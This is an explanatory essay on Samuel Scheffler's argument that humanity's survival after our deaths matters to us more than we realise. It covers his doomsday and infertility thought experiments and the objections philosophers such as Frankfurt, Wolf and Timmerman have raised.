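# Do people care about humanity's future more than they realise? Samuel Scheffler's argument and the evidence

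## What does Scheffler claim about our concern for humanity's future?

Samuel Scheffler, a moral and political philosopher at New York University, has argued since 2012 that humanity's survival after our own deaths matters to us far more than we notice. Most people assume, without giving it much thought, that humanity will outlive them. Scheffler thinks much of what they care about now depends on this assumption, including medical research, political causes and having children. If he is right, ordinary people have a large personal stake in the future of the species, whatever they believe about their duties to it.

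Scheffler (2012) first set out the argument in *The Afterlife*, two Tanner Lectures on Human Values that he gave at Berkeley that March. The first was titled "How People Who Don't Yet Exist Matter More to Us Than People Who Do" (NYU Law, 2012). The lectures became the core of a book, *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which adds a third lecture on the fear of death and the drawbacks of living for ever. The book also includes comments by the philosophers Harry Frankfurt, Niko Kolodny, Seana Shiffrin and Susan Wolf, with Scheffler's replies. In September 2013, Scheffler put the case in plain words for New York Times readers in *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*.

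Scheffler returned to the subject in Oxford's 2015 Uehiro Lectures, which he delivered in January 2016 and developed into a second book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). In their review, *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) treat the book as a sequel in which Scheffler, having argued that humanity's survival matters to us, spells out the reasons this gives us to care how later generations fare.

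### The collective afterlife and what it is to value something

By "the afterlife" Scheffler means the continued life of other people on earth after one's own death. He calls this the collective afterlife, and he calls life after death as religions usually understand it the personal afterlife. He does not believe in a personal afterlife, because he holds that biological death ends a person for good. He accepts that humanity will die out some day, but thinks people can live with that so long as they expect humanity to last for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after they are gone.

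Scheffler uses "valuing" in a more demanding sense than the everyday one. To value something in his sense, a person must believe it is valuable, be open to a range of emotions about it depending on how it fares, consider those emotions fitting, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. Many people who believe that Byzantine mosaics are valuable would not grieve over a cracked one or give up a weekend to help restore it, so they do not value mosaics in this sense.

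People who value something in this way normally see reasons to preserve it, so they have a stake in what happens to it later, even after their own deaths. Scheffler calls this the conservative dimension of valuing. He uses "conservative" to mean wanting to keep what one values, which people of any politics may do.

Valuing is also selective. Reviewing Scheffler's latest book, *One Life to Lead* (2025), in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel points out that a person can recognise the value of any number of things but cannot be attached to them all. This raises the question of how we can value people who do not exist yet, since nobody can be attached to them as individuals. On Meijers and Wolters' reading, Scheffler answers that we are attached to things that already exist, including humanity, and that these can continue only if there are future people.

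The definition makes concern for the future hard to measure. A respondent who agrees that future generations matter has reported a belief, but she hasn't said whether she would be distressed if they never came to exist, or whether she sees any reason to act.

### Five claims

Scheffler makes at least five claims that are easy to mistake for one, and some could be true while others are false. He relies on reflection rather than empirical research for all of them. He grants that guesses about how people would react to imaginary catastrophes are unreliable and impossible to verify, and asks his audience to indulge him. In a critical paper, *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, Hiller (2023) replies that how much people value future generations is an empirical question, and urges philosophers to study it with social scientists.

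Scheffler's most modest claim is that we are not indifferent to what happens after we die. He thinks few people would be indifferent to his doomsday scenario, in which they live a normal life span but an asteroid destroys the earth thirty days after their death. Someone might object that people would mind only their own present distress at the thought, but Scheffler answers that they would not be distressed if the later event did not already matter to them. Evidence for this claim is easy to find. People take trouble over their wills and over other outcomes they know they will never witness, and only a general unconcern about such outcomes would count against the claim. But wills are limited evidence of concern for humanity, because most of them benefit particular people, and a man may care intensely about his daughter's future and very little about the species.

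The dependence claim goes further, holding that many things matter to us only because we expect humanity to go on. Scheffler bases it on his afterlife conjecture, the assumption that people facing the infertility scenario, where no more children are born although nobody dies early, would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He exempts some things, such as relief from severe pain. Scheffler says that humanity's survival matters to people in its own right, and that they would see its approaching end as a reason why their work had lost some of its importance. We depend on oxygen in a different way, since nothing would matter to us without it because we would be dead, but few people care about oxygen for its own sake. The best evidence for or against him would be whether people who really expected the world to end soon lost interest in pursuits they used to find worthwhile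 or carried on with undiminished conviction.

Evidence of that sort is limited, because Scheffler distinguishes three ways in which what matters to us may depend on humanity's survival. The attitudinal thesis is that many things would matter less to us if we lost confidence that humanity will survive. The evaluative thesis is that those things are valuable only if humanity does survive. The justificatory thesis is that we have good reason to attach importance to them only if it does. To separate the first thesis from the other two, he imagines a drug that would give people in an infertile world the false belief that humanity will survive. Hardly anyone would think the drug as good as a real rescue, so people seem to think that humanity's actual survival matters, over and above their confidence in it. Scheffler admits that they could be mistaken. Psychologists can test the attitudinal thesis,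 but no experiment can show whether a poem written in humanity's last decade would be worth less than the same poem written now. A reviewer of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thought the question of how people ought to react more philosophically interesting than the question of how they would.

Scheffler's comparison claim is that, in certain respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He is comparing how much each prospect, our own death or humanity's disappearance, would damage our ability to lead what he calls value-laden lives, meaning lives of wholehearted engagement in things we care about. He does not deny that many people are terrified of dying. But everyone knows they will die, and most people still find their work and relationships worthwhile. If the afterlife conjecture is true, they would find this much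 harder if they knew that humanity was about to disappear. A good test would make the two prospects equally certain and equally familiar, then compare how far each makes people's activities seem pointless. It would count against Scheffler's claim if people who had always known they were the last generation got used to it, much as the rest of us get used to being mortal.

Scheffler also claims that we don't notice this concern. He needs this claim to explain why people are so surprised to hear of it. He thinks we take the collective afterlife for granted and so never find out how we would react to losing it, whereas we know well how we feel about our own deaths. In his view, people who dismiss the comparison claim are comparing their dread of something they fully expect with their calm about something they assume will never happen. His summary of the first lecture in the University of Oxford's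 *2015 Uehiro Lectures* series adds that people in contemporary liberal societies lack a developed set of ideas about the value of human continuity, yet are "hardly indifferent" to the fate of their successors.

It would support this claim if people ranked humanity's survival low among their concerns at first, but much higher after thinking through what its end would mean. If reflection didn't change their answers, there would be little sign of a hidden concern. The claim needs independent support of this kind because otherwise someone could explain away any apparent lack of concern by saying that people care without noticing it. Hiller grants Scheffler that studies of consumer choices may miss people's deeper values, but he also suspects that further investigation might reveal a still deeper preference for ourselves and the people around us.

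Finally, Scheffler claims that our concern for humanity's future gives us reasons to protect it. When people discuss obligations to our descendants, they stress how much our descendants depend on us. Scheffler wants to add that we also depend on them. Because future people already matter to us, he argues, we have a further reason to deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. Observation alone could not establish this claim, because it is about what we have reason to do. Evidence could still weaken it by showing that hardly anyone has this concern, since people without it would lack the reason that rests on it. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, reviewing the 2018 book, sees a practical advantage in starting from what people already care about, but wonders whether Scheffler has answered the question in his title or only shifted it.

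### Depending on future people and wanting to help them

The claim that we care more about humanity's survival than about our own could mean that we are more strongly motivated to secure it, or that we depend on it more. Scheffler mainly defends the second claim, that the prospect of humanity's end would weaken our capacity to find things worthwhile more than the prospect of our own deaths would. He says that people who find this surprising have overestimated their "independence and self-sufficiency" more than they have overlooked their own altruism.

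An activity can easily depend on something for its point without motivating us to protect that thing. A novelist might find writing pointless in a world without readers, yet never donate to a literacy campaign because it has never occurred to her that readers could run out.

For this reason, low spending on the future does not by itself refute Scheffler. Hiller points to greenhouse gas emissions, and to a very large literature in which economists and psychologists find that people discount benefits to future generations, giving them less weight the later they occur. This is good evidence of weak motivation, but Scheffler would hardly dispute it. *Not content with temporal parochialism* (Wilkinson, 2016) reports that Scheffler opened the Oxford lectures by complaining that people have learned to care about strangers on the other side of the planet while cutting themselves off from their ancestors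 and descendants, and that they struggle to feel moved by the plight of people in the future.

The distinction defends Scheffler's claim only up to a point. On his account, valuing something includes seeing reasons to act for it. People who take humanity's survival for granted have little occasion to act on such reasons. But if people believed humanity was in real danger, knew of something that would help, and still saw no reason to do it, they would not value its survival in his sense, however gloomy the thought of extinction made them. Evidence that people will give up little for the future therefore counts more heavily against Scheffler the better those people understand the risks.

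This dependence can also sound like self-interest. Wilkinson thought that, if Scheffler is right, we may have "entirely selfish reasons" to care about the distant future. Scheffler rejects that reading. According to Greaves, he writes in the 2018 book that we have an interest in the survival of future generations partly because they matter to us, so that interest cannot fully explain why they matter. Greaves finds this reply obscure.

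In the end Scheffler thinks his own distinction is too simple, because in some situations he believes we would be more motivated to save humanity than ourselves. Suppose you had to choose between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, and living longer as the only person on earth, with everyone else dying at once. Scheffler would choose the earlier death without hesitation. He concedes that this doesn't show great altruism, since a life without other people would seem to him to contain almost nothing of value. Kolodny suggested a cleaner version in which you live to old age and humanity dies out only when you do, so fear of a solitary life could not explain why anyone chose the earlier death. Scheffler mentions this version in a footnote but does not say which option he would choose.

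### Who "we" are

Scheffler writes about what "we" feel and value, a usage he borrows from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis described a "wait-and-see" way of making claims about value. The speaker starts by saying that all mankind is disposed to value something and, only when challenged, narrows the claim to everyone nowadays, then to you and me, and if necessary to himself alone. Asked how much he is claiming, he answers, "As much as I can get away with." Scheffler claims less from the start. He does not say that the attitudes he describes are universal, only that they are his own and those of anyone who shares them, however many people that may be.

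Scheffler is writing first about people who, like him, expect no personal afterlife. He is tentative about believers. The end of human life on earth might threaten them less, since they expect themselves and others to survive death, although a believer working on a cure for cancer would presumably lose interest in the project like anyone else. Hiller objects that this restriction leaves out a great many people, who are also likely to be the ones who would find their own mortality catastrophic if they came to accept it. Their reactions might well count against the comparison claim.

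Survey samples of the general public have no such limit. They include both people who expect heaven and people who expect no afterlife, so their average answer is at best a rough guide to Scheffler's "we". If a third of respondents were indifferent to extinction, he could accept the result without giving up his claim. But because he can always restrict the claim to a smaller group, we should want to know how large that group is. If most people who expect no personal afterlife were also indifferent, Scheffler would have described a temperament, perhaps one common among philosophers, and could no longer present it as a widespread feature of how human beings value things.

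## How do the doomsday and infertility stories support the claim?

Scheffler argues from two imagined disasters and his predictions about how people would react to them. He begins with the cruder one, the doomsday scenario, and asks how you would live if you knew an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after your death.

Scheffler admits that his story doesn't say how you learned about the asteroid or whether anyone else knows, and that the answers might change your reaction. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, the philosopher Travis Timmerman considers what might happen if everybody knew. Most people might stop going to work, the economy might collapse, and you might spend your last decades fighting for food, which would give you an ordinary reason to be upset. Timmerman therefore supposes that society carries on and people still meet their obligations, so that the only bad news concerns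 what happens after you die.

### Two reactions few people would have

Few people would be indifferent to the asteroid, so Scheffler infers that things other than our own experiences matter to us. He calls this the nonexperientialist side of our values. In *After the Meteor Strike*, Srinivasan gives an everyday example: we want our lovers to be faithful, not just good at hiding their affairs.

The inference is narrower than its name suggests, because dread of the asteroid rules out only the view that we care about nothing except our own experiences. As Cholbi argues in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality* (2015), someone could believe that only experiences have value and still dread the asteroid, because the last generation would suffer terror and grief and miss good years of life. Timmerman adds that such a person could regret that the world will contain less good than she had expected.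 Showing that we care about more than our own experiences is still enough for Scheffler's main argument, which depends on our caring about what happens after we die.

The asteroid would end all joy, love and creativity, but also all torture, genocide and misery, and it isn't obvious whether the good outweighs the bad. Scheffler also thinks few of us would try to work this out before deciding whether the news was welcome. He takes this to suggest that we care about more than whether the best consequences come about.

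This is much weaker evidence. An investor who hears that the market has crashed may feel sick before she knows how much she has lost, even if she cares only about the total. Scheffler concedes in a footnote that people might be jumping to the conclusion that the bad consequences outweigh the good. He doubts this but gives no argument. Timmerman suspects that people assume, without noticing, that life is on balance worth continuing. People also start weighing the consequences once they have a decision to make. Cholbi imagines that we could keep humanity going only by creating generations whose lives were barely worth living. He thinks no reasonable person would treat their poor quality of life as irrelevant.

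Scheffler thinks most of us would feel "profound dismay". He connects this with the conservative dimension of valuing, our wish for the things we value to last. Ordinarily, part of the sadness of thinking about our own deaths is that we will no longer be able to look after what we care about, but we can hope that other people will. The asteroid destroys that hope for every person, institution and way of life at once.

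Cholbi doubts that valuing something and wanting to preserve it are as closely connected as Scheffler believes. Childhood may be a valuable stage of life, for example, but it would be misguided to want to stay a child for ever. Cholbi also notes that someone who merely wanted the world to contain as much good as possible could hope for humanity's survival without any special attachment to what already exists. Our dismay is compatible with both that outlook and Scheffler's. Cholbi allows that Scheffler may never have meant to prove his own outlook, since he writes only that our reactions "support", "suggest" or "highlight" these features of our values.

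### Which projects would lose their point

People could be dismayed by the news and still carry on exactly as before, so Scheffler also needs to show that it would change what they want to do. When he says that an activity would become less important to someone, he means that she would see less reason to do it, be less emotionally invested in it, and be less convinced that it was worthwhile. Any of these could happen by degrees.

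Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. Even the best research done today may be only one step towards a cure, and the asteroid makes it much less likely that anyone will find one. Even a cure found tomorrow would lose most of its value, which lies in preventing deaths and suffering over many generations that will now not exist. Scheffler concludes that a project is especially vulnerable if its success may lie well in the future, or if its value comes from benefits to large numbers of people over a long time. Cancer research has both features, but he thinks either would be enough. He finds one or the other in much of science and medicine, in political activism, and in efforts to improve institutions or protect the environment. In a newspaper essay, he adds the examples of an engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes and a carpenter who cares about building things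 to last.

Scheffler overstates the case when he says that an immediate cure would do good for only "a very short period of time". If a researcher of thirty can expect to live another fifty years, so can many of her patients, and half a century of successful treatment would be a great achievement. The example works best for research that has little chance of succeeding within the lifetimes of people already born.

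Scheffler is less sure about artists and scholars. Their work has no practical goal that the asteroid would defeat, but they usually have a real or imagined audience in mind. A novelist facing doomsday would still have readers for the rest of her life but none afterwards, and how much she minded would depend on how much she was writing for later readers. The philosopher Roman Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, thinks most creative people want their work to be appreciated after its first reception, because otherwise it might seem no better than a fad. Scheffler says only that it isn't obvious whether historians and theoretical physicists would carry on as before.

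Scheffler is more confident that people would probably be less keen to have children if they knew the children would die no later than thirty days after their parents. Everything that goes with raising a child would lose some of its appeal too. He thinks pursuits aimed at personal comfort and pleasure would suffer least, though he wonders what anyone would find comforting in such a world.

Projects that sustain a tradition or group are also at risk. Scheffler defines a tradition as a practice whose organising purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life span of any one person or generation. Someone who trains apprentices in an old craft can think of herself as looking after it for people who will later do the same. Other people work for the future of a nation or a religious community. If the asteroid is coming, anyone who aims at the long-term survival of a tradition or group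 knows that she will fail. The effect on projects that only make use of what a tradition offers, such as playing in a brass band for pleasure, is harder to predict, and Scheffler expects people to differ.

The prospect of their own deaths does not have this effect on most people, and Scheffler's comparison claim starts from this contrast.

### Wanting a place in the future

Scheffler thinks the doomsday scenario also brings out a less familiar wish. Most of us hope that at least some of the people we love will outlive us, and he asks why. We don't want them to die young, and would rather be spared the grief of losing them. He jokes that letting all these losses coincide with our own death is a matter of "the efficient organization of personal disaster".

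But Scheffler suspects that having friends and family who outlive you also gives you what he calls a "personalized" relation to the future. You can picture the world after your death as one where you would still have a place if you could be there, "like a party one had to leave early". If everyone you cared about had already died, the future would seem more like a gathering of strangers. Belonging to a nation or a community can also provide this relation. Even if nobody remembers you in two hundred years, you can imagine being at home among your people if they still exist.

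Scheffler finds it hard to see what is irrational about the wish to be remembered, since it involves no false belief or mistake in reasoning. It may still sound silly, because death is just as final for people who are remembered, and those who remember them will soon be dead too. He also doesn't think the wish reduces to a biological urge to leave descendants. People without children have it, friends can satisfy it, and even a good evolutionary explanation would not show that it wasn't a real desire.

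Cholbi thinks a personal link with later generations will appeal to people who see their lives as a continuing story. He contrasts them with people like the philosopher Galen Strawson, who has little sense that his present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. Such people may feel no need for this link, although they could still think it better that humanity should go on. Cholbi knows of no systematic studies of how common each outlook is.

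### Minerals and unreachable goals

Oxygen is an easy case for Scheffler, because without it we would be dead. He also considers a closer parallel, a mineral whose absence from our diet would make us lose confidence in the value of our pursuits. Nobody would conclude that the mineral mattered more to us than our survival, so we need a reason to draw that conclusion about humanity's future.

He replies that the deficiency would cause us to lose interest in our work without giving us any reason to. A researcher might conclude that her work is pointless if she learned that humanity was about to end, but not if she learned that her diet lacked a mineral. We also don't value the mineral for its own sake.

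In his *Boston Review* essay on the book, Mark Johnston objects that background conditions matter only because of what they make possible. He points out that without the Big Bang there would be nothing at all, yet it would be absurd to infer that the Big Bang matters more to us than the things we actually value. He asks what importance the existence of anonymous future people has for him apart from what it makes possible. Scheffler's distinction between causes and reasons does not answer this question, and neither does the cancer example. A researcher who gives up because there will be no more patients is responding to a reason, but her reason might be entirely about patients. To answer Johnston, Scheffler has to show that we would mind the end of humanity even if no particular goal depended on its survival.

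Another objection to the cancer example is that the researcher may stop simply because it is irrational to keep pursuing a goal you know you can't reach. Scheffler agrees that her giving up is unsurprising, but he finds it surprising that so many people are happy, in ordinary circumstances, to work for goals they don't expect anyone to reach until after they are dead.

This is a good reply, partly because it appeals to something people really do. It shows that they can take an interest in results they will never see, but not how much of their motivation comes from that interest, since a cancer researcher also has a salary, absorbing problems and the respect of her colleagues. To find out, we would have to take away the long-term results and leave the rest in place, which is what we imagine in the doomsday scenario.

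### Why Scheffler turns to a novel

The doomsday scenario has a serious drawback as a test of concern for humanity. The asteroid will kill everyone you love who is still alive, which would horrify most people even if the rest of the species survived. Writing for the IEET, a think tank on ethics and technology, John Danaher reconstructs the argument and notes that people might be despairing only about their children, family and friends. Even the wish for a place in the future seems to be about particular people and groups. Scheffler chose cancer research as his main example partly because it doesn't depend on such loyalties. He also has a second story in which nobody loses a loved one early.

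Scheffler takes the infertility scenario from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*. The novel is set in 2021, when human beings have become infertile, no one has recorded a birth for more than twenty-five years, and humanity is dying out. The scenario has no victims to grieve for, only people who will never exist. If we would still find the prospect appalling, grief for our loved ones can't be the reason.

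Attachment to particular groups and traditions might explain our reaction. Scheffler concedes that many of these would die out sooner than otherwise, and that their members would mourn them. But he doubts that this explains the whole reaction, because we know that later generations will change our values and customs in ways we can't foresee and wouldn't always like, and we still care that those generations exist. He also imagines a new species of intelligent, non-human persons appearing just as we die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like, but doubts that it would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species.

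Switching from the doomsday story to the infertility story affects some projects more than others. Altshuler gives the example of saving the African rhino. There is little point in protecting a species from hunters if an asteroid is about to destroy the whole planet, but if only humans are dying out, the rhinos could outlive us, and protecting them until then might become more urgent. So a project can concern what happens long after we die without being for the sake of future people.

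James imagines people losing interest in much more than long-term projects. Even their desire for sex fades, and the British government, hoping that fertility may return, opens "national porn shops" to revive it. Theo Faron, the Oxford don who narrates part of the book, describes a rise in suicides and a universal boredom that spreads like a disease. He tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but he rarely feels pleasure, and when he does he can hardly tell it from pain.

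Scheffler uses this to suggest that even activities that don't seem to depend on humanity having a future might become less rewarding. We think of reading, learning and eating well as parts of a good human life. Perhaps our idea of such a life assumes that it has a place in a chain of generations. If so, a good meal might not mean as much to us once the chain was about to end. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 13*, applies the idea to football, asking whether fans could get worked up about this season's FA Cup if only a few more seasons remained. Scheffler makes his suggestion cautiously and accepts that some people will find it implausible.

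### The afterlife conjecture

Scheffler's argument depends on the afterlife conjecture, not on the details of James's picture. In full, the conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many sorts of activities, stop seeing reason to engage in many familiar pursuits, and become emotionally detached from many of them. It leaves open whether they would be right to react this way. Scheffler means the prediction to hold even if everyone could be sure of a comfortable old age, perhaps with robots as carers.

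Scheffler stipulates that the conjecture is true rather than trying to prove it, though he says it seems plausible to him and hopes his audience will agree. Much of his later argument, including his conclusions about the limits of our selfishness, depends on that assumption. Someone who thinks that most people in an infertile world would soon return to activities such as gardening and music can therefore follow every later step without accepting his conclusions.

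Scheffler claims little authority for James and Cuarón as guides to how real people would react. He says they had thought seriously about the subject and wanted their audiences to find the result believable. Their work is some evidence, since a novelist may notice consequences that a philosopher would miss. But readers can find several incompatible versions of the same disaster believable, and a writer of dystopias has a professional reason to choose the gloomiest. In a review for *Metapsychology*, Peter Stone objects that Scheffler shows only that the bleak picture isn't "outlandish", which is easy and falls well short of showing that it is accurate.

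Even within the fiction, society may break down for reasons other than the absence of future people. Hiller points out that society in James's novel breaks down partly because people hoard goods, knowing that nobody younger will look after them when they are old. Cuarón's film ends with the birth of a baby while rival factions go on fighting. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* regrets that Scheffler takes his examples from recent novels and films, when religious writers have struggled for centuries with the thought that the world might end at any time.

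Scheffler has one other source of support. He reports that most people with whom he has discussed the doomsday scenario find it as disturbing as he does. The Jewish Chronicle goes further and says that he has spoken to so many audiences that he has empirical evidence for his hunch. This evidence is weak, because people who go to philosophy lectures are not representative of humanity, and they can only tell him how they imagine they would feel. Johnston expects that his own predictions of how he would react in such cases would differ systematically from his real reactions, partly because he would unconsciously put himself in a good light.

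### Why we don't notice

Scheffler thinks we don't realise how much humanity's survival matters to us because we take it for granted, and only fiction and philosophy ever make us face its loss. He still thinks we underrate our ties to other generations. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, Scheffler (2025) says future people matter to us in a variety of ways, which he attributes to an "underappreciated historicist sensibility".

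This is also why Scheffler thinks people are wrong to compare their dread of death with their present calm about humanity's future. He says we should instead compare how we live now, certain that we will die, with how we would live if we were equally certain that humanity was about to disappear. Most of us know from experience that we can face our own mortality and still find our work worth doing. For the other half of the comparison, we have only the afterlife conjecture. Our present calm doesn't show how we would react, because a person who wouldn't care if humanity died out could feel just as calm today as one who would be devastated.

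## Would our activities really lose their value if humanity were about to end?

If the afterlife conjecture is true, people in an infertile world would lose confidence in much of what they now do, but they might be right or mistaken to do so. A depressed violinist can feel that her playing is worthless when it is as good as ever, and despair about humanity's future might distort people's judgement in much the same way. So we could know how people would react without knowing whether their activities had lost any value.

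### Three kinds of dependence

Scheffler treats these questions separately in three theses. On his account, what we care about depends on our confidence that humanity will survive (the attitudinal thesis), while the value of our activities (the evaluative thesis) and our reasons for caring about them (the justificatory thesis) depend on its actual survival.

To see how the three theses differ, imagine that an asteroid no astronomer has spotted will destroy the earth in sixty years. Nobody has lost confidence in the future, so the attitudinal thesis gives no reason to expect people to live differently. But if the evaluative thesis is true, many activities already lack the value people see in them. If the justificatory thesis is true, people also lack good reason to care about those activities as they do, though they have no way of knowing it.

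Scheffler imagines a drug that would make us falsely believe humanity will survive. It would restore our enthusiasm as effectively as a real rescue, but Scheffler expects us to think that on the drug we would be attaching importance to things that didn't deserve it. He concludes that we tacitly accept the evaluative and justificatory theses as well.

Preferring a real rescue to the drug doesn't settle the question, because Scheffler also holds that humanity's survival matters to us in its own right. That alone would make the real rescue better, even if nothing else depended on survival for its value. Many people would also refuse the drug just because they don't want to live under an illusion. A better test would be whether a string quartet composed under the drug would be worth less than the same quartet composed after a real rescue, and people might well disagree about that.

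The afterlife conjecture is a prediction about attitudes, so it directly supports only the attitudinal thesis. It supports the other two theses indirectly. If people would lose confidence in the value of their work on learning that humanity was about to end, they presumably think that value depends on humanity's survival, but they could be wrong.

Even this modest step relies on Scheffler's account of valuing, in which valuing something includes believing that it is valuable. Harry Frankfurt, one of the commentators in *Death and the Afterlife*, rejects that part, according to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a reader's notes on the commentaries. If Frankfurt is right, a man could be devoted to his model railway without believing that it had any value apart from his devotion. He could then lose interest in it without concluding that it was worth less than before.

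Scheffler accepts that people in an infertile world could be mistaken in thinking that their activities had lost their value. He finds this implausible where a project has a goal that extinction would defeat, such as making buildings safer in earthquakes. He is less certain about intellectual work. He imagines a historian who gives up his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and a political philosopher who sees no point in writing another article on liberty and equality. He is tempted to say they have discovered that the value of their work depended on its place in a continuing human history, but he also sees the appeal of saying that the work is as valuable as ever. We can't tell from their loss of confidence which view is right, because it would feel the same to them either way.

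### What Scheffler exempts

Some things would still matter. A man in severe pain would want it to stop even if no more children were going to be born. Scheffler also expects friendship to remain important, and perhaps become more so, because people would turn to one another for comfort. He is less sure about this, since friends usually have interests outside the friendship that help sustain it, and it is hard to say how a friendship would fare if both friends had lost faith in everything else they did.

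Humanity's survival is itself an exception. It would matter intensely to people who knew it wasn't going to happen, so its importance to us can't depend on our believing it will happen.

Games are a stranger case, because a player can care a great deal about putting a hotel on a Monopoly square while knowing that it has no importance outside the game. The hotel matters so little that the news that humanity is dying out doesn't make it pointless, because it was pointless already. Relief from pain is also independent of the future, but for the opposite reason, which is that it matters so much.

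Scheffler suggests that we enjoy games partly as a rest from the strain of pursuing things that really matter. If little still mattered, we might not want that rest, and so might no longer want to play. Or we might keep playing and settle for pretend importance, much as P. D. James's characters lavish attention on dolls and pets when there are no more babies.

These exceptions cast doubt on Scheffler's boldest claim, that without a future for humanity the idea of things mattering would lose its "secure place in our conceptual repertoire". In an infertile world, a nurse giving a patient morphine would still understand that his pain mattered, and so would the patient. If friendship and the loss of humanity's future would also matter, people would still have many uses for the idea. Scheffler can reasonably say that many things depend on humanity's future, but the bolder claim goes further than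 his own examples allow.

### What would still be worth doing

Susan Wolf, another commentator in the book, agrees that our confidence in humanity's future greatly affects how we understand our activities, and even thinks that dedicated pleasure-seekers might lose interest in their pleasures. But she sees no good reason for people to stay demoralised. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects the news to be disorienting at first but thinks we should eventually "snap out of it", because we could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

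Wolf puts most weight on the last of these. Caring for and comforting other people would still be meaningful, and many artists and scholars already hope only to contribute something small to their own generation. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife*, she agrees with Scheffler that people facing doomsday would not be happy, but thinks their lives could still have meaning.

Scheffler's doubts about friendship suggest a reply to Wolf. We often help people so that they can do something else, as when a teacher helps a girl become an engineer or a physiotherapist gets an injured dancer back on stage. If engineering and dancing had lost their point, helping people to do them would lose some of its point too. This reply works for some kinds of help but not for the most basic ones. Feeding a hungry person or sitting with someone who is frightened doesn't get its value from what that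 person does afterwards. Wolf needs only enough such activities to fill a life, and the last generation would have plenty of people to look after as it grew old.

Frankfurt thinks more things would keep their value, including, as Altshuler quotes him, "whatever we value for its own sake". He includes music and friendship, and thinks that painting a marvellous picture could be enormously satisfying even if people could admire it only for the thirty days before doomsday. A scientist might even enjoy searching for a cure that would come too late to help anyone. According to the 2014 reading notes, he suggests that people who could no longer work for the future might benefit by paying more attention to what is worthwhile in the work itself.

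Altshuler replies that Frankfurt has confused valuing a thing with valuing the work of producing it. He imagines Frankfurt stranded on an island with a quill and a scroll, knowing that the sea will cover the island shortly after his death, before anyone can find it. Frankfurt might still think philosophy valuable, but Altshuler suspects that most of us in his position would not bother to write a reply to Scheffler. Creative work is hard, and he thinks people usually get their satisfaction from producing it for an audience.

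On the island, as Altshuler realises, Frankfurt would lose his living readers as well as his future ones, whereas people in an infertile world would have an audience for decades. Frankfurt considers what we would lose if we had no contemporaries, and concludes that we need other people to be aware of us in some way, now or in the future. If he is right, a novelist in the last generation would have most of what she needs until near the end. Altshuler answers that we want appreciation to continue, and that creative work is partly a contribution to a conversation we expect to go on after us. That gives future readers some importance, but it falls well short of showing that the novel would be pointless without them.

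In a later essay, *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler (2020) argues that even hobbies come to depend on the future as people grow more committed to them. Someone may start brewing beer because she enjoys experimenting and likes the taste of the result. It is harder to imagine her becoming passionate about the craft without wanting there to be brewers after her. Even if that is right, a brewer who was sad that her craft would die out could still have excellent reasons to brew tonight. Altshuler thinks Scheffler and his critics often disagree mainly about how many projects would keep their value, and how much of it they would keep.

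According to *How the Afterlife Matters*, Oxford University Press's set of study questions on Frankfurt's commentary, he also objects that Scheffler's claims are largely empirical, so data could overturn them, and he expects people's responses to differ. Data could overturn the attitudinal thesis, but if half the population carried on cheerfully, that would not show whether the cheerful half or the gloomy half had judged the value of their activities correctly.

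He also suggests that we may want our species to continue simply because natural selection gave us that desire. Scheffler compares such desires with eyesight, which is no less real for having evolved. But a real desire can still be a poor guide to value. Eyesight helps animals survive because it is accurate, whereas a wish for descendants would spread whether or not the value of anything depended on having them.

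### How people ought to respond

Timmerman grants that people might react as Scheffler predicts and asks whether they should. He finds two principles behind Scheffler's predictions. The first is that a project is more meaningful the more it benefits beings who matter morally. He thinks this principle is hard to dispute, and it explains Scheffler's cancer example. The second is that a project gains meaning by helping to preserve what we value.

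Timmerman challenges this second principle with a story about an artist, Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition. It will have melted by dawn, there will be no photographs, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through the work, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much as she expected. Timmerman thinks she would be wrong to decide that her work was now worth less because the tradition of sculpture was going to die out, though he admits that reasonable people may disagree.

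The example seems to me to succeed against any thesis that covers every activity, and to tell us much less about ordinary work.

Timmerman has removed almost everything the future could add to a work of art. Most sculptors hope their pieces will last and that others will learn from them.

Timmerman also argues that people could make up for the lost value. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a total value of *n*, and then learns that humanity is infertile, so her research will contribute less than she thought. She is fully compensated if she takes up new projects that bring the total back to *n* or more. He claims only that most people could do this if society held together and they had many years left to live.

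Timmerman argues that most people's jobs already serve people who are alive now. He adds that extinction would create new needs, such as for therapists, and would free people from making sacrifices for later generations, so they could use up the earth's resources for their own comfort. His most important reason is that there would still be a great deal of poverty to fight. One of many researchers working on a distant cure may make little difference to when it arrives, but Timmerman thinks that with even a moderate income to spare, she could save hundreds of lives by giving to effective charities.

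If the researcher has something better to do with her time, she could have done it before she heard the news. Timmerman accepts this, and compares her to a family who spend years preparing to visit the Louvre, which burns down the night before they arrive. They go on bicycle tours and visit palaces instead, and have a better holiday than they would have had at the museum. The fire was good for them only because they would never have chosen the better holiday otherwise. Similarly, the news leaves the researcher better off only if she had been overlooking something better. Her original project has still lost most of its value, as Scheffler said it would.

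People would still have reason to regret the news even if they were compensated for what they lost. Timmerman thinks we should regret it partly because the world will contain far less good than we reasonably expected, just as we should be sorry to learn that a black hole had destroyed a distant planet shortly before intelligent life was due to appear there. People would also have built their lives around things they could no longer have. A woman who had turned down jobs and chosen a home because she wanted children would have reason to grieve, even if her life eventually went just as well without them.

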